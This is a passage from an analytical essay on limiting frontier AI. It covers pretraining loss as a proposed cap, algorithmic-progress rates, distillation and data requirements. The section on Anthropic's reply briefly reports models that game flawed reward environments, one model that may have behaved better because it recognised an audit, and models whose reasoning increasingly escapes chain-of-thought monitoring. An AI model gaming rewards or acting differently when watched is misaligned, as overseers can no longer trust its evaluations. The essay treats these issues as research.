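Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the same loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. At each position in a text, look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. (This is a geometric average, so a few very bad guesses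 pull it down a lot.)

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" answers to open problems in mathematics |
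| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model at about 0.76, it began getting answers one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research. He expects an avalanche of better pretraining methods could come as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

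An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. If Pachocki is right about the next range, the model was only 0.03 away. But he estimates the range by extrapolating from recent progress, without a theory of why anything should happen there. He acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky said more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

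The loss is still worth tracking because it doesn't saturate as ordinary tests do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. It also reflects both better methods and more compute. For that reason, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity considers it a much better basis for limits than compute, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Unlike a compute cap, a cap on the loss would not get looser as methods improve.

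Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, because a good predictor can give likely words short codes. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text. The paper predates reasoning models, which gained a great deal from reinforcement learning without compressing text any better.

### Can companies compare their losses?

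OpenAI measures the loss on its own private code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Another developer can't reproduce the measurement without OpenAI's permission, and a good score on one company's code may be a poor guide to a model's performance in law or medicine.

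Microsoft got permission, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base on the same test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

Comparing loss per token can be misleading when models use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 240 nats. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.96. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that started solving open problems. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which comes to about 0.35 for both models. Companies would still need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

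Even OpenAI's curve may have this problem. Mowshowitz notes a concern that it doesn't correct for the tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges, as OpenAI does, that the test set is small. A small set could easily distort differences of a few thousandths, but probably not the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, unless the test code happens to suit the newer models.

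Pachocki concedes several of these weaknesses. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he also lists perplexity's lack of a direct link to particular tasks and its unknown lowest achievable value. Without that value, nobody can use Barnett and Besiroglu's method on his figures, because the method needs L − E and E for OpenAI's code is unknown. Hoffmann's E of 1.69 is for ordinary text with a different tokenizer, and every model on OpenAI's curve is already far below it.

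The figures also don't show how much compute it takes to reach a given loss. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the scaling laws, responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own losses and argued that they are a useful research tool but a poor limit.

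Anthropic's loss curve starts at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and falls to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It stays there for the next two Sonnet models, until February 2025. In 2026 it falls much faster, from 0.250 in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, and 0.225 for a model that Anthropic was using only internally in November. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own data and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, not the values (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

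Kaplan compares the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so a model can have a score even if nobody has run it on all of them. 机器之心 gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, on its own code** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
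| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic, on its own data** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up but tested OpenAI's models only as the public can use them, so small differences between the companies' models mean little.

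Kaplan first objects that the loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27 points and the loss fell by 0.141. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's own figures include a smaller reversal, in which Opus 5.5 scored higher than the August internal model despite a worse loss.

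According to 机器之心, METR's analysis of 24 November concluded that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the ECI. Mowshowitz points out that in earlier years, by contrast, OpenAI's models improved with little change in loss. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, so most of the progress in that period must have come after pretraining.

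The ECI is also an imperfect standard. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to IQ. Its intervals depend on the statistical model behind it, so a ten-point gain may not represent the same improvement at both ends of the scale. This weakens METR's comparison of speeds more than it weakens Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5 and o3, which only requires the index to rank the two models correctly.

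Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their losses look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, train for a goal other than predicting the next token, or let the test data's format diverge from the training data's. These changes need not harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To look worse on the ECI, a company would have to sell a weaker model or lie about its results, which auditors could detect more easily. The objection seems right, though auditors inside the company could catch some of these tricks by measuring the loss themselves.

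The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains models on thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with scoring rules. If a scoring rule is flawed, a model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, and Anthropic found that damaged environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan also compares four models that went through post-training together. The larger ones behaved better in an automated audit, where lower scores are better. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

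That evidence is thin, as Kaplan admits. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. OpenAI has the opposite worry. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but as the loss falls, models can do more without writing anything down. Kaplan concedes this, and also that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its chain of thought better than earlier models could, but he replies that the monitoring models will improve too. Neither company has shown which danger grows faster, so limiting only one stage of training looks risky whichever stage is limited.

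Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and companies would wait before using a new model to develop the next one, as Amodei also proposes. Kaplan doesn't give a value at which anyone should stop.

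He also thinks a company might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and synthetic data. But laws like California's SB 53, which apply above 10^26 FLOP, could then fail to cover the most capable models. Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

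### Does any loss mean AGI?

No published loss can yet serve as a threshold for AGI or superintelligence. If everyone agreed to count GPT-6.2 Astra as an AGI, its loss of 0.761 would be low enough for AGI with OpenAI's post-training, but a model with the same loss and poor post-training might fall well short. A much higher loss might also be enough with better post-training. o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o, and nobody could have predicted from GPT-4o's loss how much reinforcement learning would improve such a model.

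A loss limit, like a compute limit, therefore needs a lower bound. Someone would have to show that no post-training could turn a model with a loss of 0.70 into an AGI. This claim is slightly easier to test than one about compute, because researchers could measure how much the known kinds of post-training improve a single base model.

There is no example of superintelligence to start from. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A company could reasonably pause there to look for them, as it might at any point where it expects surprises, but it would have no basis for saying that a model at 0.71 is safe.

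## What trained models show, and how fast the requirement falls

A scaling law holds for one set of methods and data, and developers keep improving both. Trained models show how much these improvements have reduced the compute needed for a given capability. GPT-4 is a good starting point because OpenAI released it in March 2023 and many later models have overtaken it. Training it took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

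### GPT-4's level since 2023

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who is also first author on MIRI's draft treaty, compares models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time, and GPT-4 scored 21.5. Scher took the models that scored at least 20 and had reasonably reliable compute estimates, and picked out each one that had used less compute than any before it. There were eight by July 2025, starting with GPT-4, and a line through their compute falls by a factor of 8.6 a year. By that line, the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell by a factor of about 150 over those 28 months, to roughly 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

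On this trend, the training compute needed to match GPT-4 fell below 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI would ban training, in about August 2024. If the same rate continued after the data end, the requirement reached 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring would begin, in the autumn of 2026.

Some open models, which anyone can download, have far outperformed GPT-4 with less training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth as much as GPT-4, and scored 65.9. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released seven and a half months earlier and trained with about ten times as much compute.

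The index probably exaggerates the fall. It gives a lot of weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for those in early 2023. EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, scored above 25, ahead of GPT-4. A critic who noticed this while discussing Scher's post said they had "no idea what's going on with that model". EXAONE may be good at the tests but much worse than GPT-4 at most other things.

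Some of the saving also comes from using more compute to run the model. Scher gives reasoning models their best score, which they get by writing out long chains of thought. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs more to run on the benchmarks than the larger model it beat because it uses many more tokens. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. A cap on training compute doesn't prevent developers from using more compute to run the model instead.

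### Turning the record into a yearly rate

Researchers usually call this fall in required compute "algorithmic progress", although some of it comes from better data. Modern estimates follow a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured rate depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Progress looks slow if the target is easy, because an old method may need only slightly more compute than a new one to reach it. It looks very fast if the target is hard, because the old method may need enormously more compute or be unable to reach it at all.

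*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which methods improve steadily over time. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3.

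This study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out most of what made later models useful. It also assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho acknowledges this is false and calls a later critique by Parker Whitfill potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth might be up to nine times slower.

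Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of capability. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed

score = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with less compute, by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values are Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, so the factor is e^1.77, or about 6.

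The weakest part of the estimate is k, because estimating it requires models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Ho's team had only three such families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of about 4. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of about 20, since a lower k means that extra compute helps less and better methods must explain more of the improvement. Including the uncertainty in each family, the yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50. The team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

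Scher drew lines like the one for GPT-4 at 12 different score thresholds, without using the statistical model. The median fall in required compute is a factor of 16 a year. The average, weighted towards thresholds with more data, is about 60. The individual estimates range from 2 a year at a score of 50 to 30,000 a year at a score of 45. The estimate at 45 is so high because its line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which was inefficient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, though training methods hadn't improved much in that week. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which may also have been inefficient, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

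Ho and colleagues had tried the same approach in an appendix and considered it unreliable. For models that scored near GPT-4, they found a factor of 10 a year, close to Scher's 8.6, though both used Epoch's compute estimates. When they shifted the range of scores down by a third of its width, the factor rose to 300.

Scher's best guess is a factor of 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200, and Ho's is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. I put more weight on Ho's guess than on the figure of 60, because better scores on popular benchmarks partly reflect training aimed at those benchmarks. But a factor of 3 now looks too low for the full process, including post-training.

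Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026, someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of its compute. A critic of his method predicted 3 × 10^23, so they disagreed much less about the next year than about the statistics. Scoring these predictions fairly would require running the 2025 version of the index on 2026 models.

### Catching up is easier than going first

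Scher measures catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. Later developers know that the capability is possible, often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on text generated by the leader's model. Progress at the frontier, where better methods help a developer reach a new capability, may well be slower.

Catch-up progress determines how long a cap can contain a capability that already exists, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If nobody has built an AGI yet, progress at the frontier is more relevant, and the estimates above are less informative about it.

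An average can also hide large differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in how much compute they need to reach the same capability. Over about three years of models, it attributes a total efficiency gain of only 7.5 times to methods shared across the industry, while compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. A cap has to constrain the most efficient developer, who may be about six years ahead of the least efficient one at that shared rate of improvement, or about one year ahead at Scher's rate.

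### Retraining with old and new methods

Developers improved their methods and increased compute at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in the historical record. An experimenter can separate them by training models today with methods from different years.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much training compute innovations up to 2023 saved. They compared a modern transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the kind that was standard before 2017, and removed newer components from the transformer one at a time. Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the innovations together saved only a factor of 7.9, apparently because some of them solve the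 same problems.

The advantage of switching from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, grew with scale. Ho reports that it rose from a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP to a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a fourfold increase for thirty times more compute.

Gundlach's team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
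| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Together | About 3,360× |

Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold for roughly the same period. If Gundlach's team is right, two innovations produced most of the gain, and much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from one old idea that helped more as companies bought more chips.

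The extrapolation assumes the curves hold over more than five further orders of magnitude in compute, though the largest models in the experiment had fewer than 30 million parameters. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team didn't test changes in data, and reinforcement learning for reasoning came too late for the study.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did vary the data. They trained models with the published methods of 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Combining the two improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. They measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks and warn that careful filtering of text may help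 small models more than large ones. Their result still supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of the gains.

### Contests to train a small model faster

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The starting version, from early 2024, took 45 minutes. The record was 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A post by Wang (2026) put it at 77 seconds in June 2026. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that AI agents have begun to set records too, including on a track for better optimisers.

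Going from 45 minutes to 77 seconds is a 35-fold improvement, or a factor of four or five a year counted from 2024. But the starting version used a recipe much like the original GPT-2's, so *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach's team, spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets a factor of about 1.6 a year. Almost all of the gain came from doing fewer operations rather than from using the chips better. The contest keeps the data fixed, so this rate excludes gains from better training text.

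The result for the full-sized GPT-2 is similar. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says the model cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, and that he could match its score for about $73 in early 2026. Chips had become roughly ten times cheaper per operation, which leaves a factor of about 60, or 1.8 per year, for everything else.

Speed contests encourage tricks that work at only one model size, and the contest's founder has said some of the winning ideas probably won't scale. But contestants saw similar gains on a model nearly three times as large. Gundlach's team found no innovation in the contest whose advantage clearly grows with scale, as the transformer's does.

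A record run takes at most about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Inspectors looking for large training runs would miss this kind of research.

### What growing gains would mean for a low limit

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress if the best innovations help mainly at large scale. They add that a cap could make such innovations harder to find, because they may look unimpressive in small tests.

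*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version. Suppose capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods, but improvements in A stop helping once A reaches T. If compute is fixed at T, better methods can never raise capability above T². The paper also gives a reason to doubt that this happens in practice. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because companies kept paying for larger runs. Under a long-term cap on compute, they would have strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university groups already do.

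I think MIRI's limit gets some protection from the way efficiency gains grow with scale, but less than it may seem. Gundlach's several-thousandfold savings already apply at 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^24 limit, so developers would keep all of them under it. The limit could block only future methods whose advantage appears above 10^24 FLOP, and researchers might still spot those in smaller models. Gundlach's team could see the transformer's advantage growing in models with a few million parameters, although they knew what to look for.

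The low rates from small experiments are also no reassurance about larger models. The rate of 1.6 a year applies at around 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP. For models near 10^24 FLOP, the only evidence is a few families of trained models and some very long extrapolations.

### When a small model learns from a large one

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The training data may be text the teacher generated or the probabilities it assigned to each token. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Ho reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities, had 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train.

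That 3% leaves out the compute that went into BERT. Suppose the teacher is the model from the first section, with 100 billion parameters and 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training. It writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters trains on them once. There are three ways to count:

| What one counts | Total |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| The same, plus the teacher's writing | 2.6 × 10^23 |
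| The same, plus the teacher's training | 6.3 × 10^24 |

MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow the student model under the first two methods and ban it under the third. The EU's rule is roughly the second method, since it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. An estimate of the compute a capability takes from scratch should include it, because the student could not exist without the teacher. If the teacher already exists and stays in use, as MIRI's draft would allow for older models, an inspector should worry about the much smaller amount of compute needed to train the student. For that purpose, Scher is right to include distilled models in his estimate. The main analysis by Ho and colleagues excludes them because it concerns the compute of the final training run. When they included the distilled models, the yearly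 factor was about 5 instead of 6, so distillation doesn't seem to explain the fast rates. But companies rarely disclose whether they used distillation, and some of the models in the main analysis may also have had a teacher.

Distillation mostly helps developers catch up. If the largest model anyone has trained took 10^25 FLOP, models distilled from it can take less compute, but copying it gives them no way to surpass it. A treaty that stopped large training runs early would therefore also leave developers without stronger models to distill into small ones. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, the same limit protects much less, even if the company never releases the model's parameters, because others can train on its answers.

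### How a fixed limit ages

Suppose a capability takes F FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. It drops to a limit L after

t = ln(F/L) / ln(r) years

The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Its last column shows when one gaming PC could train the model in a year, assuming it uses the card from Byrnes's estimate, which performs 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year at full speed.

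| Yearly factor | Where it comes from | Years to 10^24 | Years to 10^22 | Years until one gaming PC is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Retraining at small scale | 9.8 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | Ho's own guess | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

None of these rates can last forever, but nobody can say which entries in the table are impossible, because the minimum sufficient compute is unknown.

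The newer estimates weaken MIRI's case for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Its team allowed for one or two years of progress before a treaty came into force. If the compute requirement fell by a factor of 3 a year, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 achieved at the start. At a factor of 20 a year, the best guess of Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft, it would achieve what 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 did, and the upper end is close to the estimate for Grok 4. MIRI judged only that models a few times above its limit were not yet dangerous, so at Scher's rate the draft's margin could be gone before the ban on research started.

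*The Closing Window* (2026) says governments would have to lower a compute limit as methods improve. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of 6 a year, a limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP would have to be about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP five years later, which one H100 can perform in a day and a half. Well before then, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary companies and universities. *The Closing Window* expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually if methods keep improving.

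Limits that only trigger reporting have the opposite problem. The compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so more and more models cross a fixed threshold. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold. If the EU raises its threshold to keep the number manageable, it will miss more of the efficient models that match the systems it was worried about in 2023.

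### What the record leaves out

Compute estimates are missing for many of the most important models. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom disclose how they trained them, and there seem to be no published estimates for individual closed frontier models from 2026. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which gives a rough ceiling, but he didn't say which models he meant.

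Outsiders can partly fill the gap by inferring compute from results. In *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP by first identifying developers with enough chips, then searching benchmarks for lesser-known models that scored as well as models known to be that large. This is a sensible way to list candidates. But a high score can't show that a model used a lot of compute when the question is whether developers have learned to reach that score with less.

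The gaps also distort the estimated rates. Scher's line for Grok 3's level would probably have started with OpenAI's o1, which came out earlier and may have used less compute, but he had no good estimate of how much it used. A lower starting point would have made the line less steep.

Even a complete record would cover only the methods people have tried. If no model trained with 10^24 FLOP has reached some capability, a better method may still reach it with the same compute. Falcon 180B, one of the best open models of 2023, took about as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The DeepSeek model came out two years later and scored three times as high as GPT-4 on Scher's index. A regulator who had judged from Falcon that models trained with that much compute were harmless would have permitted DeepSeek's model too.

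## How much data would be needed

Better training text is a large part of why a given capability now takes less compute, so a government that wanted to contain AI might consider limiting data as well as compute. No government has set a limit on data. The amount of text needed for the same capability can vary widely with the size of the model and how much compute the developer uses per token.

### Data in laws and treaty drafts

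A regulator can count tokens or bytes, but there is no standard measure of quality, and a small amount of good text can be as useful for training as a large amount of poor text. Heim and Koessler therefore consider data a worse basis for regulation than compute. They also judge it easier to manipulate and harder for outsiders to check. Compute is also a partial proxy for data, because a regulator who knows a model's training compute can estimate how much text a developer following the usual training practice would have used, though not how good the text was.

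For models below its compute threshold, the EU AI Act lets the Commission consider "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens", but does not specify a number. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, a requirement the European Commission (2025) links to copyright. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

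The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues goes further, though it does not cap the amount of data. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the training data, and the inspectors could refuse the run if they did not see enough of it. The draft also lists data curation and generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so its ban on new training methods would presumably cover a new way of filtering text. This makes sense if the worry is that better data will let developers train more capable models with 10^24 FLOP.

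### Compute and data under a fixed recipe

Hoffmann's team at Google DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed compute budget gets the lowest loss by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula C = 6ND gives

C = 120N²

For 10^24 FLOP, N is about 91 billion parameters and D is about 1.8 trillion tokens. Because D grows with the square root of C, a hundred times more compute requires only ten times more text, or 18 trillion tokens at 10^26 FLOP. If every developer followed this recipe, a limit on tokens would be equivalent to a limit on compute.

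Developers often depart from the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 19 per parameter. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon, was trained on 15 trillion, or about 1,900 per parameter. MIRI's compute limit would have banned Falcon and permitted Llama, but a limit of five trillion tokens would have done the opposite.

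The loss formula shows how far the two can be traded. Each row below gives the same predicted loss, using the refitted constants.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.5 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | 10^24 |
| 40 billion | 6.3 trillion | 160 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 20 billion | 90 trillion | 4,400 | 10^25 |

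The amount of text needed varies by a factor of about 180. Adding parameters can't reduce it indefinitely, because the formula has a separate term for too little text, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Even an infinitely large model would need about 240 billion tokens to reach this loss. But that minimum applies to one training method, in which the model reads each token once, and people evidently learn in some other way.

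### What a child gets by on

By adolescence, a child has heard or read on the order of 10^8 words. Large language models train on 10^13 tokens or more, roughly 100,000 times as much. An adult who takes in 25,000 words a day reaches about 3 × 10^8 by the age of 30. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth would reach 2.6 billion by the same age.

People reach human-level ability after taking in a few hundred million words, helped by their other senses and what they are born with, so this is an upper bound on the text required. If AGI has to cover a thousand professions, a thousand specialists with no overlap in what they had read or heard would have taken in 3 × 10^11 words, about a thirtieth of 10^13. Scher and colleagues cite the gap between how much data people and models need as a reason to restrict research, since it suggests that much more data-efficient methods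 remain to be found.

The usual objection is that children learn from more than words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have around two million fibres, and if each carries 10 bytes per second, the child has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, has received 4 × 10^13 bytes, so by this count the child has had 25 times as much data.

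Raw bytes exaggerate the difference, because what the eye sees changes little from one moment to the next. All that visual data cannot be necessary either, since Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight when he was about a year old and became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. His case shows that an upper bound on data need not include 10^15 bytes of video, though it does not show that text alone would have been enough, because he could still touch, hear, act on the world and perceive the results.

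Evolution is harder to dismiss, even though the genome stores little data. It holds about as much information as two billion tokens of text compressed by a model like Chinchilla, and adding that to a childhood's worth of words still gives a total thousands of times smaller than a modern training set. But evolution also gives children a good starting point for learning, and, as with compute, engineers who cannot find an equally good one may need far more data than a child does.

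### How much an adult remembers

Another approach is to estimate how much of this input a person keeps. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 10 gigabytes. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly holds things that a language model also knows, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that these would compress to about 10 billion bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives 100 billion bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would keep about as much, and Byrnes thought even that rate seemed high.

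Byrnes loosened the estimate in June 2024 after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which alone might take 3 gigabytes. Byrnes is now more comfortable with a ceiling of 100 gigabytes, or about 10^12 bits.

A training set of ten trillion tokens holds nearly 3 × 10^13 bits even after compression at Chinchilla's level, about 30 times the looser ceiling on how much a person knows. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, reportedly found it implausible that people could store so much less than language models and still be more capable. Byrnes replies that people's advantage is in working out how to do unfamiliar tasks, which depends more on how the brain learns than on what it has stored.

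These figures cannot serve as data requirements, because a learner may have to see far more data than it retains. They do lend some support to the objection about the senses. The 3 × 10^8 words an adult has encountered carry only about a billion bits at Chinchilla's level of compression. If the brain holds 100 billion bits, Byrnes's ceiling, nearly all of them came from somewhere other than language, but the true figure may be far lower.

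### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, which started in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from so little data. Teams train models on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. The standard tracks allow up to ten passes over the text but do not limit FLOP (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026), so a team can use as much compute per word as it likes.

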